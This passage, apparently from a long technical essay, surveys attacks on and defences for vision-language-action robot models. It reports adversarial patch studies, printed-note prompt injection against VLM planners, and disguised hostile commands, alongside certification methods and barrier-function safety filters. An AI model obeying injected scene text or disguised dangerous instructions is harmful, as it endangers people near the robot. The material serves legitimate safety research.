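An attacker wants a printed image that misleads the robot for hours from every angle, which limits the images that will work. This limit hardly helps the verifier, because a proof has to rule out even an image that misleads the robot once, from one angle, while the arm is passing someone's hand.

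A guarantee limited to patches below a certain size is more useful. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested patches of different sizes against OpenVLA in simulation, with full access to the model. Patches covering at most 1% of the image had a modest effect, but the failure rate was 77% at 2% of the image and 99% at 5%. A guarantee against very small patches might therefore be worth having, although it would not cover a poster or a patterned tea towel. The owner also can't count on noticing a patch, since the study used an image generator to make its patches look like ordinary pictures.

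### Patches that work on other models

Attackers usually need a network's weights to design a patch, so a company might protect its model by keeping the weights secret, unless a patch made on a public model also works on the private one.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, used OpenVLA to make a patch and tested it on OpenVLA-OFT, a faster model fine-tuned from the same base. OpenVLA-OFT's average success rate fell from 98.25% to 5.75% in the setting they call simulated and to 40.25% in the one they call physical.

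The word "physical" is misleading here, because both figures come from LIBERO, a simulator of tabletop tasks that nearly all of this research uses. Lu and colleagues made the patch for the simulated setting on a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO tasks, and the patch for the physical setting on a version trained on recordings of real robots. The 40.25% is thus the success rate of a simulated robot facing a patch made from real footage. Lu and colleagues attribute the weaker effect partly to smoothing and mechanical slack in real robots, but these runs used no real robots. A mismatch between the real footage and the simulator seems a better explanation.

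The patch transferred poorly to π0, an earlier model in the π series with a different architecture and training data. π0's success rate fell from 92% to 86% in the simulated setting and to 83.5% in the physical one. Han and colleagues also found weak transfer when they tried the same attack on π0-FAST, a relative of π0. The model failed 26% of the time with the patch and 20.8% of the time with a harmless picture in its place.

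A year later, keeping the weights secret looks like much weaker protection. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) made patches using FastWAM, a world action model, and laid them on the table beneath the object the robot had to handle. For comparison, they also used FastWAM to remake earlier attacks. Each entry in the results table shows average success over 400 simulated runs.

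| Model | No patch | Random pattern | Method of Lu and colleagues | Best patch by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM, the source model | 95.5% | 62.3% | 48.8% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 81.0% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 74.5% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 66.3% | 49.3% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 49.0% | 24.3% |

Liu and colleagues made the patches without using any information about the other four models. The method that had barely affected π0 in 2025 also cut its success rate to 49% here, so the source model and the patch's position may matter about as much as the method. π0 still succeeded more than 70% of the time against even the best patches in most other spots on the table.

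The patch's position also determines which part of the task fails. In tasks with two objects, Liu and colleagues moved the patch under the second object. The success rate fell to about 3%, and in nearly nine out of ten failed runs the robot had handled the first object correctly.

The column for random patterns is also worrying, because π0's score fell by 17 percentage points with just an unfamiliar place mat that wasn't designed to mislead it. Any measurement of an attack needs this comparison, since part of the drop may come from the robot's trouble with anything new.

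*VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why patches transfer between models. A VLA of any architecture has to locate its own arm in the picture before it can plan a movement. The paper's patch weakens the network's response to the real arm and produces a response typical of an arm somewhere else. It caused an average failure rate of 63.7% across 12 models, compared with about 18% to 21% for older attacks. A plain picture of a robot arm was also more effective than several of those older attacks.

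### Printed patches and real robots

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the most carefully counted test on a real robot. An arm controlled by OpenVLA had to put a bottle into a pot or move a toy tiger from one bowl to another. With an 18-centimetre printed patch in view, success fell from 72% to 12% on the first task and from 58% to 8% on the second, over 50 trials per condition. The attackers had information from inside the model, and the patch faced the camera almost directly. The test did not include a harmless print for comparison, but the drops of 60 and 50 percentage points were much larger than those caused by random patterns in most of the simulated tests.

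Han and colleagues showed a more visible effect, though they report only one real task and no trial counts. They put a printed patch in front of the camera while an arm was moving a slice of bread to a basket. The arm froze, continued when they removed the patch, and froze again when they put it back. Lu and colleagues also ran a small test, with three tasks and three repetitions, and the robot failed every time.

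### How feedback can help the attacker

Feedback gives a robot a chance to correct its mistakes. The robot on a rail, which halves its distance to the target at every step, soon recovers from a single knock. If something pushes it by 1 centimetre at every step, it settles 2 centimetres from the target, which is still tolerable.

A patch that stays in view can corrupt the measurement the controller uses to correct the robot's position. If the patch makes the target appear 30 centimetres to the right of its true position, the controller works as designed but brings the robot to a point 30 centimetres off. If the patch makes the robot perceive itself on the wrong side of the target, every correction moves the robot farther away. An error of 1 centimetre then grows by half at each step and reaches 58 centimetres after ten steps.

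In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a robot can recover after an adversarial patch is removed. They pasted the patch into the simulated camera images of OpenVLA-OFT, removed it two seconds after it began to affect the robot's actions, and counted how often the robot still finished its task in the time left. For comparison, they disturbed other runs with a random patch, or with errors as large as those the adversarial patch caused but in arbitrary directions.

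| Disturbance during the two seconds | Long tasks finished | Shorter tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Random patch | 95.7% | 93.3% |
| Errors of equal size, new direction each time | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Errors of equal size, one fixed direction | 87.0% | 85.4% |
| Adversarial patch | 36.2% | 39.3% |

So feedback corrects large errors, even persistent ones, but it is much less effective against the errors that the patch produces. Wu and colleagues don't know why. The adversarial errors point in similar directions from one moment to the next, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the robot usually recovered from errors in one fixed direction.

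No object left the workspace, and every failed run reached the time limit, so some of these robots might have finished if given longer. Wang, Han and colleagues also found that short, tightly constrained tasks were harder to disrupt, because the robot could correct small deviations before the end.

### Failed tasks and broken physical limits

Nearly all of these figures count tasks that the robot did not finish. If the robot freezes while holding a slice of bread, the attack counts as a complete success, even though nobody was harmed. Lu, Liu, Fu, Wang and Han, with their colleagues, all measured task success or failure. Han and colleagues also measured how consistently the robot carried out an action the attacker chose, such as freezing or moving forward. Wu and colleagues came closest to a physical measurement by counting the time steps in which the robot touched its surroundings. On the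 long tasks, the average was 8.9 with the adversarial patch, 3.9 with a random patch and 0.5 with no patch. None of these studies reports contact forces or whether the robot came too close to a person.

The studies therefore don't show that a patch can make a robot exceed a physical limit, and for some limits it can't. For instance, the 2.07-metre separation in the stopping example holds whatever the network does. A separate safety filter can give similar protection if it has its own reliable sensors. But if the system that detects people is a neural network with a camera, an attacker could target that network instead.

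Misleading images and objects are a bigger problem for proofs that depend on what the network does. Many of the braking proofs relied on the network to brake in time, but the surrogate's pictures contained no patches, so those proofs don't cover images with patches. Moving forward on command could also be dangerous, even at a permitted speed, if the arm is holding a knife.

### Training on attacks and detecting them

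Simple image clean-up hardly helps. In simulation, Wang, Han and colleagues' patch made the robot fail in 81.0% of runs without a defence, 80.2% when they blurred each image and 79.2% when they compressed it.

Adversarial training, which adds attacked pictures to the training data, does better. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on pictures with patches and tested it on new patches from the same kind of attack. They switched to the fine-tuned model shortly after the attack took effect, with the patch still in view. On long tasks, the undefended robot finished 7.7% of runs. The fine-tuned model finished 48.7% if it took over after 0.4 seconds, but only 21.8% if it took over after two seconds. On shorter tasks, it finished 85.7% and 45.2% after the same delays, compared with 21.4% for the undefended robot. Ordinary changes to the training pictures, such as different lighting, did not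 help. These results are useful to a developer, but they give no bound on what a new kind of patch could do.

Detection is where having a body really helps. A patch can change where the arm appears to be, but it can't change the readings of the sensors in the joints. Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, use this to check the camera:

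1. From the joint angles, the known shape of the arm and the position of the camera, they calculate which parts of the picture the arm should cover.
2. They compare the network's internal response to each part of the picture with its typical responses to the arm and to the background. This shows where the network perceives an arm.
3. If the two locations are too far apart, the system raises an alarm and hides the suspicious parts of the picture from the network.

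The method needs no examples of attacks and no retraining. Wang, Li and Xu report that it detected a range of transferable patches on OpenVLA and π0 better than existing detectors, and also worked on a real arm. They then designed attacks to evade the method by leaving the arm's appearance intact, and these attacks did less damage. A chatbot has no comparable second source of information about its input.

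However, the check covers only the robot's own body. A patch that changed how a cup looked to the network, but not how the arm looked, might raise no alarm because the cup has no joint sensors. An alarm also has to come quickly, because Wu and colleagues could rescue few runs after two seconds.

### Randomised smoothing

Certified defences are meant to guarantee protection against every attack of a stated size. The best known is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019. It uses only the network's outputs, so it avoids the loose bounds that make large networks hard to verify.

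The method adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the network on each, and returns the most common answer. As *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, if one answer is sufficiently more likely than the others, no change to the picture below a certain size can alter the result. That size is the certified radius:

*R* = (*σ*/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂) )

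Here *σ* is the strength of the noise, *p*₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer, and *p*₂ is an upper bound on the probability of the second most common answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

The formula works because the noisy copies of two similar pictures overlap. If an attacker changes the picture by an amount *d*, the probability of the top answer can fall from *p*₁ to no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − *d*/*σ*). With only two possible answers, the result stays the same as long as this lower bound is above one half, which is true when *d* is below *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*₁).

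The certified radius is far too small for patches. With noise of 0.25 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the radius is 0.58 if 99% of the noisy copies produce the same output. Changing one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1 already has size 1, and a patch of 50 by 50 pixels that changes each value by half the range has size 43. Certifying against that patch at the same level of agreement would require noise of about 19 times the full range from black to white, which would completely obscure the picture.

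Even weak noise can make a controller perform much worse. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) smoothed several controllers with noise of 0.10, and their success rates without an attack fell to about 65%. The paper therefore recommends using the unsmoothed controllers, but the certificate doesn't apply to those.

### Certificates for patches and for whole runs

Other methods are designed for patches. PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) covers parts of the picture with masks, placed so that at least one mask hides any patch up to a given size. If the classifier gives the same answer for every pair of masks, no such patch can change the result, whatever is printed on it, so the method does not have to consider the 7,500 colour values. On a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object, it certified correct answers for 62% of pictures against a patch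 covering 2% of the area. The method is hard to apply to a robot because a mask can hide the cup as well as the patch, and continuous joint targets will rarely agree exactly from one pair of masks to another.

In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) come closest to a certificate for a VLA. They use a second classifier to sort a model's free-form output into fixed categories, such as commands for a service robot, and apply smoothing to the category. The guarantee requires a known limit on that classifier's error rate. They also find that 100 to 1,000 times fewer noisy copies than usual are enough, which matters for a robot that has to decide several times a second. The instruction can be left free of noise, as *SafeMed-R1* (2025) does with the questions to a medical model, but the certificate then covers only changes to the image, not hostile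 instructions.

Such a certificate covers only the category of one response to one picture, not the exact movement or what happens over the next ten minutes. No published certificate appears to cover a full VLA in a closed loop, and *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists certified robustness for whole trajectories as an open problem.

In principle, certificates for single pictures could be combined to cover a whole run. If no permitted patch can change the robot's first action, the robot reaches the same second state as it would have without the patch, and the same reasoning applies at each later step. But every picture in the run needs a certificate. If each had a 62% chance of getting one, independently of the others, the chance of ten in a row would be under 1%, and π0.7 gets through ten pictures in about five seconds. Even if every picture were certified,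 the certificates would show only that the patch makes no difference, so the robot could still do something dangerous that it would have done without the patch.

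## Instructions in ordinary language

Every proof described so far either fixed the instruction in advance or left it out. But people who buy a robot foundation model will give it instructions in ordinary language, so a verifier has to cover those instructions too.

OpenVLA's language model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁹⁰ (32,000²⁰) instructions of 20 tokens. That number alone does not rule out a proof. A small colour picture has far more possible versions, around 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁰, and bound propagation can still cover a great many of them at once. But bound propagation needs a region of similar inputs, and there is no obvious way to define one for sentences.

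### No useful distance between sentences

Counting the tokens that differ is the obvious way to measure the distance between two instructions, but it can put opposite requests close together and equivalent ones far apart. "Turn the stove off" is one token away from "turn the stove on" and several away from "kill the heat under the pan". An instruction of 20 tokens has about 640,000 neighbours that differ in one token. At a tenth of a second each, a computer could run the network on all of them in 18 hours for one picture, but this would not test equivalent requests that are worded very differently.

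A tool could also measure distance between the vectors that represent tokens, and pass a small box of vectors through the network. But words that occur in similar sentences tend to have similar vectors, and "on" and "off" occur in nearly the same sentences. A box wide enough for synonyms would often also contain opposites, and most points in it would correspond to no word.

Similar instructions can call for different actions, whereas a slightly grainier picture of a cup calls for the same action as the original. If a tool proved that the robot acts the same way on every instruction in a region where the correct action changes, it would have proved that the robot acts wrongly on some of them.

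People can define a better region by hand. In 2019, Jia and colleagues certified text classifiers against every combination of substitutions from a list of synonyms for each word. With five options for each of six words, one set of interval bounds covers all 15,625 possible sentences. But someone has to decide what counts as a synonym, which is hard even for short robot commands. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to write paraphrases and another to screen out those that changed the meaning. One of the researchers then judged that 78 of the 240 approved paraphrases, or 32%, changed the task.

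### How rewording affects success

Developers fine-tune each LIBERO version of OpenVLA on ten instructions and test it on the same ten, character for character. Li, Tan and colleagues measured 85.6% success with the original wording and 47.6% with a paraphrase, using 250 simulated runs for each. The drop was about as large when they counted only the paraphrases that a researcher had accepted.

Much smaller changes in wording can also affect whether a robot succeeds. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) tested π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7. The model turned on a simulated stove in all 50 runs when told to "switch on the stove", but in only one of 50 when told to "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" in another instruction lowered its success rate by 56 percentage points. Writing "Pepsi" in lowercase raised the success rate of the older π0 by 44 points, although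 its developers had already trained it on varied phrasings.

Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance, since Watts and Cui compared 426 pairs of phrasings for π0.5 without correcting for the number of tests. On tasks from π0.5's fine-tuning, 44% of the pairs differed significantly, compared with 5% on other tasks, which is roughly what chance would produce. The model seems to depend on exact wording mainly in tasks where it learned during training to respond to the words.

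Newer models have the same weakness to varying degrees. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on LIBERO with the usual instructions and with two published sets of altered instructions.

| Model | Usual wording | LIBERO-Plus wording | LIBERO-Para wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.9% | 91.1% | 82.2% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1% | 89.0% | 75.7% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9% | 83.9% | 74.3% |
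| π0.5 | 96.5% | 86.0% | 71.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.6% | 89.1% | 70.5% |
| FastWAM | 96.6% | 67.0% | 51.2% |

Only the runs of GR00T-N1.7, π0.5 and FastWAM met the benchmark's standard for strict comparison, but the pattern holds among those three. The usual scores show almost none of the difference between models. The models also rank differently on the two altered sets, with Cosmos Policy second on one and fifth on the other, so a robustness score depends a good deal on who wrote the paraphrases.

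Li, Tan and colleagues trained OpenVLA for about another hour on paraphrased instructions, after which a new paraphrase made almost no difference. After the same amount of extra training on the original wording, a new paraphrase still lowered performance by 32 points. Developers should train on paraphrases, although this doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the next new wording.

### Robots that follow the scene instead

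In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) deleted the instruction altogether. OpenVLA-OFT still completed 69.1% of LIBERO tasks, π0.5 completed 51.7% and π0 18.5%. On the tasks that involve picking out one object, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate hardly changed, falling from 98.4% to 98.2%. On a group of ten tasks that share one scene, however, the three models succeeded between 3% and 10% of the time, no better than a robot that always performs the same one of the ten.

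The researchers then gave the models new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes. π0.5 carried out the new instruction in 13.2% of runs and the task it had learned for that scene in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. When the researchers removed the object used in the learned task, average success on one group of new instructions rose from 20% to 40%.

The training data probably explain much of this. Demonstrations in one scene usually show only a few tasks, so a model can predict what to do from the picture alone. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit that found fewer than 2% of the instructions in VLA training data are linguistically unique.

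Language affects what these models do, but they don't always follow instructions. In 21,350 simulated runs, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) found that OpenVLA-OFT follows the instruction when nothing else identifies the task, but ignores it when the layout identifies the task. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports that altered instructions do change the robot's behaviour, but the robot often switches to another movement from training that doesn't satisfy the request.

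Instructions in ordinary language complicate the choice of what to prove. One natural requirement is that paraphrasing an instruction must not change what the robot does. A robot that ignores all instructions would meet this requirement, so an engineer would also have to require that different requests lead to suitably different behaviour. Both requirements depend on what a sentence means, which nobody knows how to write as a function of its tokens.

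### Written words in front of the camera

A network that can read also receives words through its camera, so controlling what people may say to a robot does not keep language out. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, using a table with plastic fruit and vegetables and three coloured baskets. They placed a printed note on the table, photographed the scene and asked a vision-language model to plan the robot's next move. They ran 5,670 trials, including some with a harmless note. When the note was misleading, the plan matched its aim in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. No robot carried out the plans, and all three models are more than a year old.

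Writing such a note requires no knowledge of the network and no computation, unlike making the patches in the previous section. Simple defences, such as telling the model to ignore written text or masking the text in the image, substantially lowered the attack's success rate. But a robot that ignores writing may be unable to sort parcels or tell salt from sugar.

*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) explains why no simple rule can determine which written notices a model should follow. A notice that a microwave is out of order should override a request to use it, while a stranger's note should not, and the image doesn't show who wrote either. Across seven models, those with better perception tended to respond more to both legitimate and misleading notices. The researchers had one model extract the text and another judge whether to follow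 it. They report that this kept over 95% of the helpful responses and reduced responses to misleading notices to about 3%. That is a good result, but the judge is another network that someone would have to verify.

In the closed-loop formula, words now reach the network through the camera function *h* as well as through *ℓ*, so limiting *ℓ* alone does not limit all the language the network receives.

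### Hostile instructions

Robots that use a language model to plan share its vulnerability to manipulated requests. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, describes tests in which such robots rejected openly malicious commands but accepted dangerous ones when the wording disguised their purpose. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports a separate study in which every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm.

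Barez also co-wrote *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, April 2026), which argues that robots need several layers of protection that take context into account. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) summarises the proposal as explicit written rules for the model, checks at several stages of the system, and training data about safety. These measures should reduce risk, but none of them proves that a robot is safe.

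Part of the difficulty is that whether an instruction is dangerous depends on the state *x* as well as on *ℓ*. A chatbot can refuse certain requests whoever makes them, but a robot told to pour hot water can safely do so over a mug and would scald someone if it poured over a hand. A filter that examines only the words therefore cannot be enough, even with a perfect list of forbidden sentences.

### A fixed list of commands

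The simplest way to recover a bounded problem is to accept only commands on a list. The template "put the *object* in the *place*", with 20 objects and 10 places, gives 200 commands. Each command is a fixed *ℓ*, so the methods for controllers and cameras apply to each command separately. The complete braking proof for grey pictures took 1,043 GPU-hours, so 200 proofs of that size would take about 24 years on one GPU or a year on 24. A company could afford that much computing, but no one has such a proof for a VLA.

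The engineer must also verify sequences of commands. If every command provably ends in the same resting position, with the gripper empty and the objects in positions the next proof covers, the 200 proofs are enough for any sequence. Without such a condition, there are 40,000 ordered pairs to check, and longer sequences add more.

If the owner picks a command from a list on a screen, nobody has to interpret a sentence. If the owner speaks and a language model chooses the closest command, the robot's physical safety is still covered for everything on the list, but the model's choice is unverified. Watts and Cui narrowed the wording of requests without reducing it to a finite list. A language model analyzed which phrasings worked in simulation and wrote 10 to 20 rules, such as never changing "plate" to "dish". A second model then used the rules to rewrite each request once before the robot started.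 This raised π0's success rate by a relative 16 to 27% on twelve tasks that weren't used to write the rules.

*ProGAL-VLA* restricts what the controller receives instead of what the user can say. A planner turns the request into a short phrase such as "grasp green mug", a matching step picks one of at most 16 detected objects, and the controller receives only that object. The robot handled the wrong object in 6.3% of runs, compared with 41.2% for OpenVLA. The paper calls the matching step "verification", but the step only selects the detected object that fits best and doesn't prove anything. A neural network represents each object as a vector of 1,024 numbers, so an engineer can't go through the possible goals one by one. According to the paper, the controller also never receives the verb, which seems a serious drawback because a robot should be able to tell whether to lift a mug or wipe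 it.

A robot limited to a fixed list of commands can't take open-ended requests. The list also doesn't restrict a robot that acts on text it sees in the room, unless the proof for each command covers such text too.

### Translation into a formal task language

A formal language can describe many more tasks than a list. The usual choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which combines simple statements that are either true or false with words such as "and", "not", "always" and "eventually". The request "put the cup on the table, and stay away from the stove while it's on" becomes

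◇ *cup_on_table* ∧ □ ( *stove_on* → ¬ *near_stove* )

Here ◇ means "eventually" and □ means "always". A program can convert the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that goes through a plan step by step and accepts or rejects it.

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built a guardrail called RoboGuard on this idea:

1. A designer writes general safety rules in ordinary language.
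2. A language model that never receives the user's request applies the rules to a map of the surroundings. It writes LTL formulas about the actions available to the robot, such as going to a particular region.
3. The system expresses the planner's proposed plan in the same terms and runs it through the automaton.
4. If the automaton accepts the plan, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the system falls back on the safety formulas.

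Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies the formulas, whatever the planner proposed. In experiments with hostile instructions, the share of unsafe plans that the robot executed fell from 92.3% to under 2.5%. Since the theorem has no exceptions, the remaining unsafe plans presumably satisfied formulas that did not cover the danger. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee depends on whether the formulas match what the designer meant by safety.

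RoboGuard translates the designer's rules, but proving that a robot did what its user asked requires translating the request as well. Language models are much better at writing valid formulas than correct ones. In *LTLGuard* (2026), the best setup for a model with 12 billion parameters wrote valid LTL 92.8% of the time and correct LTL 67.1% of the time. For PDDL, a language for planning problems, the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports over 96% valid output but only 24.8 to 34.2% correct on one benchmark. The largest current models probably do better. But the remaining errors are hard to catch, because every later step uses the valid formula as the task, even when its meaning is wrong.

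*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) classified the errors in its failed translations. In 32 cases the formula left out part of the requirement, in 18 it lacked a word such as "always", and in 23 it could be true even though the requirement was violated. In the stove example, leaving out □ makes the second half apply only to the first moment, so a robot that waited a second before reaching over the hot stove would pass the check.

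Two recent methods reduce the problem without removing it. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, replace free text generation with a series of questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers. This suits a formal language with a strict syntax, though the classifier that answers the questions can still pick a wrong answer. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) guarantees a correct translation with a user-chosen probability for requests drawn from a stated distribution. At 95%, a household that gives 40 instructions a day could expect up to two wrong translations a day, and the guarantee does not cover requests from outside that distribution. The robot could read the formula back in plain words, but the user would have to notice the missing "always".

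So this approach cannot guarantee that the formula matches the meaning of the words. It also excludes requests that nobody can break down into true-or-false statements, such as making the room look welcoming. And it needs a way to determine from camera images whether, for example, the cup is on the table.

### Safety for every instruction

An engineer can also treat the instruction as a disturbance instead of interpreting it. The requirement must then hold for every instruction *ℓ*. The 2.07-metre separation already meets this standard because it holds for any controller.

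In principle, a tool could try to prove more by enclosing the vectors of all 32,000 tokens in a box at every position and passing the boxes through the VLA. The resulting bounds would almost certainly be as wide as the motor limits, so the engineer would learn nothing beyond what the simpler calculation had shown. Verification is more promising for a small network that sits between the large model and the motors and that developers design to be safe for every context input.

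The drawback is that the requirement can't refer to what the robot was asked to do, so a robot that never moves satisfies it. The same speed limits apply whether someone asks the robot to hand them a towel or to hit them.

### How much the motors narrow language down

The best reply in favor of physical grounding is that, however open-ended language may be, its effects all pass through the same motors. OpenVLA outputs seven numbers at each step, each from one of 256 bins, so there are 256⁷, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, possible actions. Whichever of the 10⁹⁰ instructions it receives, its output at each step must be one of these actions.

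An engineer can check some requirements by looking only at the robot's actions and disregarding the sentences. These include limits on speed, force and distance to a person, and zones that the arm must not enter, because they concern the robot's motion now and in the next second or so. Barez reaches the same conclusion by considering attacks, and asks for zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake that works when the AI fails.

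But this narrowing disappears over many steps. Over 100 steps, OpenVLA has about 10¹⁶⁸⁶ possible action sequences, far more than there are 20-token instructions. The motors' limits on each movement do little to restrict what the robot can do in a minute, including harm that involves no unusual speed or force.

Meeting physical limits also doesn't show that the robot did what someone asked. Suppose a patient asks for the blue box of pills and the robot brings the red one from ten centimetres further left. Both movements can satisfy the same limits on speed, force and distance. The same problem appeared in experiments by Fang and colleagues, where π0.5 carried out its old task instead of the requested one in 60.9% of runs. It could have done so without breaking any physical limit, so a robot could be proven physically safe and still usually do something other than what it was asked.

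In defense of the physical argument, a finished task is often a physical state too. LIBERO's simulator judges success by checking a condition for each task, such as whether the moka pot is on the stove. Once a person has written the condition, we can check whether the robot obeyed by looking at where the objects end up. But people wrote those conditions for 130 tasks, and a household robot would need a new one for every new request.

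A vision-language model's judgment of whether a robot has completed its task can also depend on how the goal is worded. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, gave such models 2,390 recordings of real robots and asked how far each robot had got with its task, using 21,673 paraphrases of the goals. Rewording the goal could change the verdict on the same recording from failure to success. The verdicts of models trained specifically as judges changed considerably less.

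## A small checked layer between the model and the motors

The strongest response to the problems with cameras and language is to verify a much smaller component between the large model and the motors, and leave the large model unverified. A printed patch or an unusual paraphrase can still change the large model's commands, but the motors receive only those the small component lets through.

The usual component is a safety filter, which checks each proposed action before the robot carries it out and replaces any that are unsafe. One example, SARA shield, can only replace an unsafe action with a stop. The filters built for VLAs instead try to steer the arm around an obstacle so the robot can still finish its task.

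### Control barrier functions

Most of these filters use a control barrier function, a function *h* of the state that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. For a gripper near a glass, *h* could be the gap between them. The filter permits a command only if

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α h*

where *α* is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, so the gripper may approach quickly from far away but must slow down as it gets closer. With *α* = 10 per second, a gap of 10 centimetres may shrink at up to 1 metre per second and a gap of 1 centimetre at up to 10 centimetres per second. If the inequality always holds, the gap after *t* seconds is at least *h*(0)e^(−10*t*), which never reaches zero.

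The filter also tries to change the model's command as little as possible. At each step it solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*_VLA‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α h*

Here *u*_VLA is the velocity the model outputs and *u* is the velocity the arm receives. Suppose the gripper is 2 centimetres to the left of a tall glass, and the model commands 30 centimetres per second to the right and 40 upwards. The inequality limits rightward speed to 10 × 2 = 20 centimetres per second. The closest permitted command is 20 to the right and 40 upwards, so the gripper still rises at the commanded speed. If the model had commanded 15 to the right, the filter would have changed nothing.

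The inequality is about continuous time, but robots act in steps. At 20 commands per second and *α* = 10, one command can close at most half of the remaining gap, so the gripper still never touches the glass. With *α* = 30, one command could cover one and a half times the gap, so the gripper could hit the glass.

The function also has to account for how quickly the robot can change speed. Using the gap as *h* works only if the gripper can do so almost instantly. A mobile robot that needs 56 centimetres to brake requires a function that includes the braking distance. The value function from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does this, but it is very hard to compute for an arm. The filters described below avoid the problem by assuming that the arm carries out each velocity command exactly.

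### A barrier filter for VLAs

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, present AEGIS, which they describe as the first system to combine control barrier functions with a VLA. It works as follows:

1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a picture, and names the one obstacle most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton.
2. An object detector finds that object in the picture, and depth cameras turn its part of the picture into a cloud of 3D points.
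3. The system fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the points. A second ellipsoid of fixed size surrounds the gripper.
4. The barrier function measures the separation between the two ellipsoids, and the optimisation corrects each command before the arm carries it out.

The first step is necessary because a robot that avoided every object could never pick up a cup. The last step takes about 0.36 milliseconds, roughly a fiftieth as long as the VLA takes.

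Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS with π0.5 in 1,600 simulated runs, with obstacles near the target or in the arm's path. The share of runs without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because an obstacle the arm knocks over can block the view of the target. But success fell from 54.3% to 46.3% on the longest tasks. Hu and colleagues note that the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training data, such as high above the table, and that the VLA may then behave erratically.

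AEGIS comes with a theorem that the gripper will never hit the obstacle, provided that the system has picked the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper. The robot still collided in 31% of the runs. Hu and colleagues attribute the collisions to errors in perception and to the rest of the arm, which the filter doesn't guard. At least one source of error is part of the design, because the system removes stray points by discarding the fifth of the points farthest from the centre, so the ellipsoid may leave out the neck of a bottle.

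In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) reran and extended AEGIS. The new filter puts five ellipsoids around the gripper, wrist and forearm, and follows a moving obstacle by tracking points in the camera image. A run counts as a disturbance if the obstacle moves more than a millimetre, not counting any motion the experiment gives it.

| Obstacle | Filter | Obstacle disturbed | Task completed | Completed without disturbance |
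|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still | None | 83.4% | 60.0% | 15.1% |
| Still | AEGIS | 30.8% | 64.9% | 49.8% |
| Still | Five ellipsoids | 27.0% | 60.3% | 51.7% |
| Mostly moving | None | 65.6% | 62.9% | 29.4% |
| Mostly moving | AEGIS | 35.7% | 62.6% | 44.9% |
| Mostly moving | Five ellipsoids | 27.3% | 61.4% | 50.4% |

Perception errors explain only part of the remaining disturbances. When Agarwal gave the five-ellipsoid filter the obstacle's exact shape and position, the robot still disturbed the obstacle in 14.4% of runs. Several other assumptions of the theorem fail in practice. The arm holds each command for a whole step, and the filter predicts the forearm's motion only approximately. Most seriously, when the optimisation has no solution, and so the filter can't find a safe command, the system carries out the VLA's original one.

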